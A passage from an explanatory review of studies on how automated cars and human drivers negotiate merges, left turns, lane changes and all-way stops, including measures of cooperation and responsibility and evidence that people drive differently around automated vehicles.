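People looked at the automated car for significantly longer than at the other participant's car, from both lanes. They also reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, at the end of a merge with the automated car. The researchers report that the merges that felt less safe were those from the slip road, where the automated car was already on the motorway.

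In the questionnaire, 13 of the 20 participants said cars of different colours behaved differently. These 13 rated the size of the difference at an average of 3.75 out of 5. One participant wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the green and grey cars "aggressive, reckless".

Those comments point to a possible weakness in the controller's model of people, which assumes that drivers know the automated car's plan. Several participants could not tell whether the car would speed up or slow down. If they guessed wrong, they would have responded in ways the controller had not predicted. The controller might then have changed its plan, which would have made the car even harder to predict. The experiment did not test this explanation.

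All 13 also said they had changed how they drove. Five took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to merge ahead, seven became more cautious, and one reported only a slight change. A controller with one fixed model of the human driver would have trouble with both groups, since the same behaviour by the car made some people speed up and others hold back.

### Would the usual score have passed this controller?

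The Delft team conclude that someone who relied on traditional measures, meaning collision counts and the order of merging, would have judged the automated car's merging comparable to a person's. That conclusion is reasonable for those two measures. Under nuPlan's scoring, the 11 collisions would have lowered the automated car's average score by only 2.75 points out of 100, even if all of them had been its fault.

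But the usual score also includes comfort, and the evidence does not fully support the conclusion on that point. Participants complained of "abrupt speed changes" and of a car that did not accelerate smoothly. Limits on acceleration and jerk might have revealed the same fault without human participants. The published results do not include the automated car's acceleration or jerk, so readers cannot tell whether it would have stayed within those limits.

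The result also comes from only one version of one controller. The Delft team replaced the original model of how the car moves, changed the limits on acceleration and steering to match their simulator, and retuned the weights in the controller's reward. Different weights could have made the controller gentler or easier to predict, so the participants' reactions may reflect the retuning as much as interaction-aware control itself.

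Looking time is an uncertain measure of workload. People may look longer at a car because they find it hard to understand, but also because they have decided to be careful or because its colour is unfamiliar. The researchers measured total looking time, so a longer merge could raise the figure even if the driver glanced across no more frequently. Comparing the share of time spent looking would remove that effect.

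The simulator had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see a car beside or behind them. Some found the headset tiring, and the researchers think this may have reduced head movements in later runs. If the order of runs was random, tiredness should have affected encounters with people and with automated cars about equally. However, *An Evaluation of the Merging Interaction between Humans and Interaction-Aware Vehicles* (Scarí, 2024), the thesis in which the experiment first appeared, says in its abstract that participants drove with each other and "subsequently" with the automated car. If the automated runs all came last, tiredness and practice could account for part of the difference.

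The colours may have mattered more than the missing mirrors. One participant said they used the colour to anticipate dangerous behaviour and get ahead of the car. Once people had learned to distrust green and grey cars, they may have felt less safe as soon as they saw one, even on runs where it drove well. The questionnaire also asked directly about colours, which could have prompted some people to find a difference. Showing some participants cars in two colours, all driven by humans, would show how many people report a difference when there is none.

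The researchers excluded runs with collisions from the later analysis to concentrate on typical merges. This probably makes the automated car look better, because the exclusion removed a larger share of its encounters and people are unlikely to have felt safe in those runs. The lower ratings for perceived safety come from merges without a crash.

Looking time, reported safety and the written comments measure different things, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that this car was harder to merge with than another person was, at least for a small group of young drivers in a simulator. It is unclear how much harder. Scarì has published the raw driving and eye-tracking data as *Data underlying the MSc. thesis*, and other researchers could use them to check the order of the runs and the length of each merge.

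### A merging experiment at Tsinghua University

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, also had people drive against an automated car that reacted to them. They recruited 36 drivers, half with an aggressive driving style and half with a defensive one, for a simulator with a 360-degree screen. Each drove on a motorway while an automated car signalled and tried to join from the slip road, and could choose whether to let it in. Each driver then filled in a questionnaire about trust in automation. The researchers used the answers to sort the encounters into 21 with high trust and 15 with low trust.

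Defensive drivers with high trust left the largest margins. Their shortest time headway, the time the car behind needs to cover the distance to the car ahead, had a median of 2.44 seconds. Among defensive drivers with low trust, the headway fell as low as 0.84 seconds. When aggressive drivers had low trust, the automated car slowed markedly to merge.

The jerk readings show how a comfort score can miss such differences. The highest reading was 2.47 m/s³, among aggressive drivers with low trust, and the automated car's jerk was consistently lower than the human driver's. A typical limit is 4 m/s³, so the automated car would have stayed within it in every group.

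It's less clear that trust caused the differences. The drivers answered the questionnaire after the merge, so an uncomfortable encounter could have lowered their trust. There were also only 36 encounters across four groups, or nine per group on average.

The controller makes its own estimate of trust while driving, and this estimate has a separate problem. The software simulates many possible futures for the human driver's car and labels each one as moving forward, dropping back or uncertain. It then calculates

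$$p = P(\text{forward}) + P(\text{back}).$$

If 70 of 100 simulated futures are forward, 10 are back and 20 are uncertain, the trust level is 0.8. It measures how predictable the driver is, so even a hostile driver who firmly closes the gap to keep the automated car out would receive a high trust level.

The controller also rewards the automated car for being predictable itself, by favouring a large difference between the probabilities of the car's most likely and second most likely actions. This measure resembles legibility, but the controller calculates it from its own model, and a nearby driver can still find the car hard to predict. To test legibility, researchers would have to ask people to predict the car's next move, as the Delft framework suggests.

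In simulations of the same merge, the controller achieved a higher average speed and lower maximum jerk than a version without the trust estimate, which supports the design on the usual measures. An important advantage of the Delft experiment is that its participants also merged with each other. Without that comparison, a researcher cannot tell whether a short headway or a low rating is a reaction to the automated car or a normal part of merging.

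### Replaying a human driver

Tests with people are hard to repeat exactly, because the same person may drive differently the next time. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) presents a simulator in which a person drives a car with a keyboard. The simulator records the drive and replays it against different planners, so each planner can be tested against the same human driving.

The demonstration used one human-driven car, whose driver behaved aggressively towards the automated car. One planner used the IDM. The other predicted that the human driver would keep the same speed and direction for a short time, and used this prediction to slow down early or change lanes. With the second planner, the automated car changed lanes and the two vehicles came into closer contact.

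Replay makes the comparison between planners fair in one respect, since both are tested against the same recorded movements. But as usual in log replay, the other car does not react to what the planner does, and nobody is in it to report how a new manoeuvre felt.

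## Measuring give-and-take in left turns

Several teams have tried to calculate how much a driver in a traffic recording gave up for someone else, using only the recorded path and speed of every vehicle. Researchers can't give these drivers a questionnaire, as they can with simulator participants.

Many studies examine the left turn across oncoming traffic. Where people drive on the right, a driver turning left without a green arrow has to cross the path of cars coming the other way. Those cars normally have priority, but their drivers sometimes slow down to let the turning car through.

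### How much another driver's time counts

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how a person divides rewards between themselves and someone else. It is an angle, φ. A driver with angle φ chooses the action with the highest value of

$$g = \cos\varphi \; r_{\text{self}} + \sin\varphi \; r_{\text{other}},$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is the driver's own reward and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's.

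Suppose an oncoming driver can either go first, which delays the turning driver by 4 seconds, or yield and lose 3 seconds. If each second lost counts as −1, the oncoming driver values going first at −4 sin φ and yielding at −3 cos φ.

| Type of driver | φ | Value of going first | Value of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 2.83 | −2.12 | Goes first |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | −3 | Goes first |
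| Prosocial | 45° | −2.83 | −2.12 | Yields |
| Altruistic | 90° | −4 | 0 | Yields |

The driver yields when 4 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ. This happens when tan φ is greater than 0.75, which means φ is above about 37°. An egoistic driver ignores the other driver's delay, a prosocial driver counts both delays equally, and a competitive driver counts the other's delay as a benefit.

Researchers estimate φ by running this calculation backwards. A driver who yields in the example must have an angle above 37°, provided the costs are right. The full path narrows the range further, because it shows when the driver began to slow and by how much.

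Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) brought SVO into research on automated driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They first learned from recordings what drivers generally seem to value. Their software then calculates the path a driver would choose at each of a range of SVO angles, and compares these paths with the one the driver actually took. The angle whose path fits best is the most likely, and the software updates this estimate as the encounter goes on. The researchers assume that each driver's plan is the best response to the other's, so neither driver leads, whereas the automated car led in Sadigh and colleagues' controller.

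The method was tested on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline prediction treated other cars as obstacles that would stay in their lanes. Compared with this baseline, predicting how egoistic drivers would respond to each other reduced the squared error in position by 5%. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted the encounter reduced the error by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the encounter reduced it by 25%.

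This shows that the angle helps predict where a car will go. It is weaker evidence that the angle measures concern for others, since almost any adjustable number fitted to a driver's recent movements should improve a prediction somewhat.

The estimates did change in plausible ways. In one merge, the driver on the motorway first left too small a gap and appeared egoistic. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, the estimate became more prosocial, and the merging car moved in. The driver then closed the gap and appeared egoistic again. Across the recordings, merging drivers were more competitive than the others (p < 0.002).

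The method works only while the cars are interacting. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate until the two cars began to compete for the same space. It then settled close to 80° and drifted away after the merge.

### Left turns at a junction in Shanghai

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, found SVO awkward for driving because some rewards belong to both drivers. Avoiding a crash, for instance, benefits each of them. They therefore replaced the other driver's reward with a group reward and called the resulting angle, θ, the interaction preference value (IPV):

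$$U = \cos\theta \; Z(R_I) + \sin\theta \; Z(R_G).$$

The individual reward $R_I$ rises as the driver makes progress and falls as the car strays from its natural path through the junction. $Z$ puts the two rewards on a common scale. The group reward is

$$R_G = (N - n_m + 1)\, d_m^2,$$

where $d_m$ is the smallest distance between the two planned paths, $n_m$ is the time step at which it occurs and $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. A positive IPV counts as cooperative, zero as selfish and a negative value as competitive. (Zhao and colleagues intend $R_G$ to reward drivers for delaying the conflict as well as for keeping apart. As printed, the first factor is largest when the closest moment comes early, which appears to do the opposite.)

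To estimate a driver's IPV, the software draws many candidate values between −90° and 90° and simulates a virtual driver with each one. It weights each candidate by how closely the virtual driver's path matches the real driver's, then takes the weighted average. If candidates of −45°, 0° and 45° received weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the estimate would be 22.5°.

A camera on a building above one Shanghai junction recorded 210 cars turning left and 801 going straight between 4:00 and 5:40 pm. Zhao and colleagues selected the turns that pedestrians and cyclists had not affected and paired each turning car with each oncoming car it met, which gave 613 pairs. Many pairs share a turning driver, so the data contain far fewer than 613 independent encounters.

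The table gives the average IPVs, converted to degrees. The last column shows how much sooner the turning car would have reached the crossing point if both cars had held their speed.

| What the turning driver did | Turning driver's IPV | Oncoming driver's IPV | Turning car's lead at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded | 11° | 1° | −5.6 s |
| Went first, cooperatively | 15° | 3° | 2.8 s |
| Went first, competitively | −19° | −2° | 3.5 s |

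Turning drivers who yielded were mildly cooperative, while the oncoming drivers, who had priority, appeared almost purely selfish. Zhao and colleagues split the turning drivers who went first into two groups by the sign of their IPV. The cooperative group took a straighter line through the junction, which moved the crossing point away from the oncoming car.

The competitive drivers tended to start with a larger lead, though the difference fell short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.07). Post-encroachment time (PET) did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that drivers pushed ahead mostly when they had time to spare.

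The oncoming drivers' values near zero may be weak evidence of selfishness. Each value is a weighted average of candidates spread evenly from −90° to 90°, so a path that fits every candidate equally well scores zero, the same as a selfish driver. An oncoming driver who is more than five seconds ahead and drives on could score close to zero because they had nothing to respond to.

### When giving way is the wrong thing to do

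Zhao and colleagues argue that an automated car that always gives way can break the customs that human drivers rely on. They began by simulating four turns. The oncoming driver had the average human IPV for that situation, and the turning car was either cooperative (22.5°) or competitive (−22.5°).

With a lead of 2.5 seconds, only the competitive car collided. With a lead of 3.5 seconds, neither car did. The competitive car made about the same progress as the cooperative one but was less safe because it left a smaller time gap.

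Left-turning drivers in Shanghai repeatedly moved off firmly when they had a clear lead. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as an early signal that the driver won't stop, which lets the oncoming driver adjust smoothly. They conclude that "simply acting cooperatively might not be socially acceptable". The recordings show that drivers behave this way, but not that the oncoming drivers expected or approved of it.

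In one recorded encounter, the oncoming car would have arrived first but kept slowing down. The driver turning left accelerated and completed the turn with about three seconds to spare. During the turn, the software classified the turning driver as competitive and the oncoming driver as cooperative. If the turning driver had insisted on yielding, both cars would have slowed for each other and neither would have gained.

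Zhao and colleagues also mention a worry that people will learn to bully cars that always yield. They cite Millard-Ball's 2018 article, which is about pedestrians, and offer no data on drivers.

They then tested several planners against an endless stream of simulated oncoming cars, whose IPVs came from the recordings. One planner always cooperated, weighting individual and group rewards equally. A second did the same but became competitive when the oncoming driver seemed cooperative or when the planner itself had a lead of more than three seconds. It got through narrower gaps but crashed in some runs. A third used the same switching rule and also predicted how the oncoming driver would respond to its moves. It completed more turns in front of drivers willing to yield than any other planner did.

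These results do not show that constant cooperation was the problem. No planner in the comparison both predicted responses and stayed cooperative throughout, so the third planner's success may have come mainly from its predictions. The simulated drivers also followed Zhao and colleagues' theory, which favours a planner built on it.

An experiment with fifty drivers gives more direct evidence. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and met automated cars at a junction with yield signs, where one or both vehicles turned left. One automated car always yielded, one never did, and one used a model trained on encounters between people to decide. Each matched the driver's approach speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the three cars, and *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles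 via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed the drivers' movements.

The always-yielding car waited until the junction was clear, so the human driver could have gone first every time. According to Broaddus and colleagues' counts, the automated car still crossed first in 48 of 199 encounters, including 14 of the 75 where the human driver had the right of way. In these cases the person presumably held back too.

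Broaddus and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the drivers' use of the pedals. In one layout, neither vehicle had clear priority. When the always-yielding car ended up crossing first there, the fitted driver accelerated early, waited and braked, then accelerated again. This pattern suggests a driver who started to go and then lost confidence. The counts show that yielding every time leaves some encounters unsettled, because the other driver has to recognise the offer and accept it. They do not show how long the drivers waited.

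### Who made room for whom

SVO and IPV describe a driver's preferences. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) takes the more concrete approach of measuring which of two parties acted to avoid a collision. Wenzel and Probst, of the Honda Research Institute Europe, study robots that move among pedestrians.

In the simulation, a robot and a human walker start 20 m apart, and each has to reach the other's starting point. Each either steers around the other or goes straight at constant speed, which gives four combinations. If neither gives way, they pass through each other instead of colliding.

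| Measure | Neither gives way | Only the human gives way | Only the robot gives way | Both give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's average speed (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Robot's highest jerk (m/s³) | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Clearing distance (m) | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Lowest time to collision (s) | 0 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 4.79 |
| Conflict intensity | 10.26 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| Responsibility (robot, human) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

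The two middle columns have the same clearing distance and the same time to collision (TTC), although in one only the human gave way and in the other only the robot did. Speed and jerk do differ, but the robot that doesn't give way is faster and smoother, so it would wrongly get the higher score on the usual measure of progress and comfort.

The two measures in the bottom rows start from a prediction. At each moment, the software works out how close the centres of the two would come if both kept their present speed and direction. If that distance is $D$ and the two have radii $s_1$ and $s_2$, the conflict potential is

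$$CP = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{s_1 + s_2}\right).$$

Conflict potential is 1 when two vehicles are on a direct collision course and 0 when they would just miss. Conflict intensity adds up this potential over the whole encounter, so it is lower when the vehicles resolve the conflict early. Responsibility is the share of the initial conflict potential that one vehicle removed by changing its own speed or direction.

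For example, suppose each party has a radius of 0.5 m and their centres would pass 0.25 m apart, so the conflict potential is 0.75. The robot veers slightly, which raises the predicted distance to 0.5 m and lowers the potential to 0.5. The human then steps aside far enough to reduce the potential to zero. The robot has removed 0.25 of the original 0.75 and the human 0.5, so the robot's responsibility is one third and the human's is two thirds.

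In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) added a measure of how much each party made the conflict worse. They also simulated a robot crossing a square with 20 walkers in it. The walkers' median share of the responsibility was about 99% when the robot ignored everyone, while the robot's median share was about 33% when it used the same avoidance method as the walkers.

Both studies simulate robots and pedestrians, so the measures would need several changes before they suited cars. The calculation assumes that a robot would go straight on at a steady speed if nobody else were there, which is reasonable in an open space. A car turning left has to slow down and steer even when the junction is empty, so the calculation would give its driver credit or blame for movements that the junction required. Probst and colleagues suggest allowing for curved paths, which would remove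 part of the problem.

Circles also fit cars poorly. A circle around an ordinary car has a radius of about 2.4 m. Two cars passing safely in opposite lanes, with their centres 3.5 m apart, would have a conflict potential of about 0.27 even though neither driver needs to do anything.

The expected split of responsibility also depends on who has priority. Two people walking toward each other might be expected to share the work of avoiding a collision equally, but a driver turning left is supposed to wait for oncoming traffic. Under the rules, the turning driver has a responsibility of 1 and the oncoming driver has 0.

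George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, build such expectations into their measure. They count the accelerations open to driver $j$ that would not lead to a collision, and compare that range with the range $j$ would have had if driver $i$ had made the expected move. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

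$$F_{i,j} = \frac{V_j(\text{expected}) - V_j(\text{actual})}{V_j(\text{expected})}.$$

If a driver turning left is expected to wait but turns anyway, reducing the oncoming driver's safe options from 100 units to 60, the score is 0.4. George and colleagues call a positive score assertive and a negative one courteous. The tester has to define the expected move, which could come from a formal set of traffic rules. A car that stops needlessly to let others through would also be scored as courteous, so this measure would not detect excessive yielding.

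### How much a path can reveal

All these estimates depend on assumptions about what drivers want. In the left-turn example, suppose the oncoming driver is in no hurry, and a three-second wait bothers them only as much as one second normally would. They would then yield at any angle above 14° instead of 37°, so yielding would show much less concern for the other driver.

Zhao and colleagues checked this by re-estimating the IPVs in one encounter with two altered rewards, one that measured progress differently and one that added comfort. The precision of the estimates changed, but they rose and fell in the same pattern. This gives some confidence in trends within an encounter, but a test on a single encounter provides little evidence about whether 15° means the same thing in different studies.

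Part of the difficulty is that a single angle records the ratio between two weights but not their size. A driver with weights of 1 for themselves and 0.2 for others has the same angle, about 11°, as one with weights of 0.1 and 0.02. Tian and colleagues object that the angle therefore doesn't distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little about anybody, including themselves. They add that drivers can't see where others are trying to go, and can realistically consider only other drivers' safety and comfort. They therefore give their simulated drivers separate weights.

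Hesitation can also look like kindness. A driver who slows down to read a street sign may follow the same path as one who slows to let somebody turn. Wang and colleagues describe a measure that could help separate the two, by testing whether one driver's path becomes easier to predict once the other's is known:

$$\Delta = \log p(x_B \mid x_A) - \log p(x_B).$$

If knowing car A's path raises the probability of car B's path from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is about 1.4, which suggests that B was responding to A. Δ should be near zero if B's driver was reading a street sign instead. But the measure cannot distinguish a considerate driver from a frightened one, because both respond to the other car.

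Driving customs also vary from place to place, and the Shanghai figures come from less than two hours of rush-hour traffic at one junction. The method needs only recorded paths, so researchers could repeat it elsewhere and use the local average. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their pattern holds in other kinds of encounter.

A local average would still not determine which value a car should aim for. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but that a car might become more competitive while merging. Probst and colleagues say that their figures alone do not show whether someone behaved well. A walker who takes no responsibility is being unhelpful in a head-on encounter, but has done nothing wrong when a robot overtakes from behind.

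The researchers recommend comparing different ways of handling the same situation. In one of their simulations, a robot could pass to the left of two people, to the right of them or between them. On average, it took the most responsibility when it went left and the least when it went between them, which matched the researchers' ranking. They plan to compare the measures with recordings of people, and suggest user studies of how much responsibility people expect a robot to take.

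## How human drivers behave around automated cars

The simulated drivers in nuPlan and BehaviorBench respond the same way whether a person or software is driving the ego vehicle. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, notes that researchers simulating mixed traffic usually make a similar assumption, adding more automated cars without changing the model of the human drivers. If people drive differently when an automated car is nearby, such tests could give wrong estimates of both the car's safety and its effect on traffic.

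### One car with two appearances

Jenness, Benedick and colleagues tested whether a car's appearance alone changes how people drive around it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published their report, *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, in June 2026. The study's trips took place in 2019 on motorways in Maryland, where nobody was testing automated cars at the time.

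The researchers made 48 trips in a Cadillac CT6 around a fixed loop. On 16 trips, the car looked ordinary. On the other 32, it had a pod on the roof, an illuminated sign, and the words "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" on its sides and rear. The sign read "Automation ON" on half of these trips and "Automation OFF" on the other half.

The same researcher sat at the wheel on every trip. On half of the marked trips and half of the unmarked ones, the researcher supervised Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed, and kept both hands out of sight. On the rest, the researcher steered by hand and let the speed vary. Because the marked and unmarked trips had the same mix of driving styles, any difference between them should come from how the car looked. The experiment doesn't show how people respond to the choices an automated planner makes.

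A second researcher in the back seat watched 3,758 drivers pass on the left. Radar and a forward-facing sensor measured the gaps to other cars.

| What nearby drivers did | Ordinary appearance | "Self-driving" appearance | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for more than 2 s while passing | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 758 of 2,558 (29.6%) | Yes |
| Looked surprised | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 137 of 2,558 (5.4%) | Yes |
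| Moved to a lane further away instead of passing alongside | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 128 of 2,686 (4.8%) | Yes |
| Tailgated (less than 1 s behind for at least 20 s) | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 177 of 1,448 (12.2%) | No |
| Cut in less than 0.6 s ahead | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 117 of 869 (13.5%) | No |

Drivers also took longer to pass the marked car, averaging between 5.5 and 6 seconds, compared with about 4.5 seconds for the ordinary car, across 3,528 timed passes. Occupants of 28 cars appeared to photograph the marked car, and none photographed the ordinary one.

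Video of the drivers' faces was too poor to use, so the observer, who knew which version was on the road, judged the glances by eye. This may have inflated the difference in long glances, but it probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference. The passing times came from video and did not depend on judging where drivers looked.

The differences in cut-ins and tailgating were not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a real effect. The true rate of cut-ins could be about five percentage points higher in front of the marked car, or two points lower. Long glances may also be a hazard in themselves, since earlier research linked looking away from the road for more than two seconds to a higher crash risk.

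Drivers may have stared only because the car looked odd. To check this, Jenness and colleagues compared the two signs, which made the car look almost equally strange. Drivers looked surprised more often when the sign read "Automation ON" (6.7%) than when it read "Automation OFF" (3.9%), so at least some of them seem to have reacted to what the sign meant. Drivers also tailgated less with "ON" (10%) than with "OFF" (14%). That difference may be chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and a test across all six combinations of appearance and driving style found no significant effect on tailgating.

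### Lane changes around Waymo cars

Recordings from public roads show how real automated cars drive, which the Maryland experiment did not. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, studied 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which BehaviorBench also uses. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and its cars recorded the traffic around them. For each lane change, the researchers examined the car that changed lanes and the car it moved in front of.

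They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that places each case in the group whose average it most resembles. They set the number of groups to two, then named the groups "cooperative" and "defective", after the choices to cooperate or defect in game theory.

The algorithm used ten measurements for cars changing lane, including how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the car crossed the line. The manoeuvre took an average of 4.6 seconds in the cooperative group and 3.6 seconds in the defective group. For the car behind, the algorithm used four measurements of speed and acceleration. The car's hardest braking averaged 3.0 m/s² in the cooperative group and 1.2 m/s² in the defective group.

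| Car changing lane | Car behind | Lane changes | Lane changer cooperative | Car behind cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 5,397 | 56.9% | 25.5% |
| Human | Waymo | 1,706 | 61.4% | 33.1% |
| Waymo | Human | 533 | 69.0% | 32.5% |

By these labels, Waymo's cars cooperated more than people did, and people cooperated somewhat more with a Waymo car than with each other. A human driver behind slowed for a Waymo car in 32% of cases (173 of 533) and for another human driver in 25% (1,376 of 5,397).

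This extra braking was probably not courtesy. A driver who brakes because a car has cut in front gets the same "cooperative" label as one who brakes to make room. In the cooperative group, the cars behind also slowed by an average of 5 m/s between the seconds before the lane change and the seconds after it. That is a large drop, and some drivers may have been slowing for a queue or a red light.

The data also include only completed lane changes, so they leave out any driver who closed the gap and kept a Waymo car out. The recordings came from Waymo's cars, so even the encounters between two human drivers took place near an automated car. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method and warn of inaccuracies in the dataset.

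### How often a lane change is a social dilemma

Chung and colleagues also asked how often drivers face a social dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Each driver has four possible payoffs:

- $R$ if both cooperate
- $P$ if neither does
- $T$ for defecting while the other cooperates
- $S$ for cooperating while the other defects

The situation is a dilemma for that driver if

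$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if either $T > R$ or $P > S$. The condition $T > R$ represents greed, because the driver does better by exploiting someone who cooperates. The condition $P > S$ represents fear, because cooperating alone is worse than not cooperating at all. A situation with both is a prisoner's dilemma, and one with fear alone is a stag hunt.

For example, suppose the payoffs for the driver behind are $R = 3$, $T = 5$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. Holding speed gives that driver a higher payoff than making room, whatever the other driver does. But if both drivers reason this way, the driver behind gets 1 instead of 3.

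Nobody can read such payoffs off a recording. The researchers estimated them from the speeds, accelerations and gaps just before each lane change, by finding the values that best explained the cooperative and defective labels. In their model, the probability that a driver cooperates is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (U_C - U_D)}},$$

where $U_C$ and $U_D$ are the expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting. A larger $\lambda$ means that the driver follows the payoffs more consistently. If cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting and $\lambda$ is 1.87, the estimate for a human driver behind another human driver, $p$ is 87%. When a Waymo car changes lane in front, the estimate for $\lambda$ is 2.35 and $p$ is 91%. Chung and colleagues conclude that people behave more predictably around automated cars. The comparison is fragile, though, because doubling $\lambda$ and halving every payoff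 would give the same predictions.

Of the 7,636 lane changes, about 4% were dilemmas for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind. For human drivers behind, the share was 9% when another human driver moved in front of them and 17% when a Waymo car did. Only 33 lane changes were dilemmas for both at once.

These figures suggest that most lane changes don't put the two drivers' interests in conflict in this way. But every weakness in the labels also affects the figures, and the model predicts the labels only moderately well. It correctly identified 47% of cases, averaged over the four combinations of cooperating and defecting.

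### Who waits at an all-way stop

At an American all-way stop, every approach has a stop sign and none has built-in priority, so drivers settle the order among themselves. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* examines 2,609 encounters at these junctions, 864 from Waymo's recordings and 1,745 from Lyft's. The table gives the average post-encroachment time (PET) and the average peak braking the second car would have needed to stop before the point where the two cars' paths meet.

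| Who went second | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PET (s)** | | | | |
| Human after human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Human after automated car | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Automated car after human | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |
| **Required braking (m/s²)** | | | | |
| Human after human | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Human after automated car | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
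| Automated car after human | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The automated cars, especially Lyft's, left long gaps when they went second. Human drivers followed an automated car through the junction sooner than they followed another human driver. In Lyft's recordings, their gap was 0.8 seconds shorter behind an automated car in crossing encounters and 1.3 seconds shorter in merging ones. The difference in Waymo's crossing encounters was 0.25 seconds, which could be due to chance.

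Drivers also needed to brake harder after an automated car. The researchers suggest that people could not tell whether the car was yielding or going, so they slowed down late. The result would be the same if people were confident that the car would clear the junction and saw no need to slow down early. The required braking averaged less than 1 m/s², far below the 4 m/s² threshold for abrupt braking. The averages are therefore weak evidence of danger, although a few encounters could still have been serious.

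### Do people exploit cautious cars?

A driver who expects an automated car to give way has a reason to push in front of it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, tested this in a driving simulator by varying how the automated car drove. People were more likely to exploit a conservative car, and aggressive human drivers cooperated less.

Making the automated car more aggressive had mixed effects on human drivers. When the two vehicles travelled side by side, the drivers became more passive, but their manoeuvres became riskier, with shorter times to collision. In head-on encounters, the drivers insisted on their right of way more often.

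Hearing about automated cars can be enough to change how people drive around them. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments on this effect. In a simulator study by Trende and colleagues, the researchers told participants that automated cars drove in a way that avoided collisions. Participants pulled out in front of these cars more often than in front of human-driven ones, although both kinds drove much alike. Soni and colleagues used a car disguised as an automated one on a real road. Drivers said they could safely merge into smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and the gaps shrank further after drivers were given positive information about automated cars.

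In recorded traffic, exploitation is harder to identify. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* looks for it with a measure called time advantage:

$$TA = \frac{d_f}{v_f} - \frac{d_l}{v_l}.$$

Here $d$ is a vehicle's distance from the shared point, $v$ is its speed, $l$ marks the vehicle that eventually went first, and $f$ marks the one that followed. Suppose a human driver is 20 m away and an automated car is 15 m away, both moving at 5 m/s, so the automated car is on course to arrive a second earlier. If the human driver goes first anyway, the time advantage at that moment was −1 second, which may mean that the driver pushed ahead.

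Negative values were more common when people went ahead of Lyft's cars than when they went ahead of Waymo's. The researchers conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's cars more often, probably because those cars drove more cautiously.

But the measure works poorly at stop signs. A waiting driver is barely moving, so the formula predicts a very late arrival, even if that driver got there first and is due to go next. Some of the negative values could therefore come from ordinary turn-taking. The comparison between companies is more informative, since this problem affects both. But Lyft recorded only in Palo Alto, California, and Waymo in six cities, so local driving habits may also have contributed to the difference between them.

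Reddy and colleagues' own experiment suggests that drivers are cautious around automated cars rather than exploiting them. In a driving simulator, 114 people joined a main road from a side road with a stop sign. In the mixed scenarios, half the traffic was automated. The automated cars kept a time gap to the car ahead of either 1.5 seconds ("less defensive") or 3.5 seconds ("more defensive"), depending on the participant's group, and in some scenarios participants could recognise them by sight. At the junctions, the gaps between cars on the main road always came from the same range, 3 to 10 seconds, so any difference in behaviour there reflected what participants had come to expect after seeing the automated cars drive earlier in the trip.

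The researchers built a mathematical model from the participants' choices and used it in a traffic simulation with up to 75% automated cars. Drivers on the side road waited longer as the share of automated cars rose. Delays were longest with less defensive cars that drivers could recognise, and with large numbers of more defensive cars.

A simulation that ignored the change in human behaviour underestimated delays by up to 75%, so a real delay of 20 seconds could appear as 5. In those cases, people were presumably rejecting gaps they would have accepted in front of a human driver.

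### Why the results conflict

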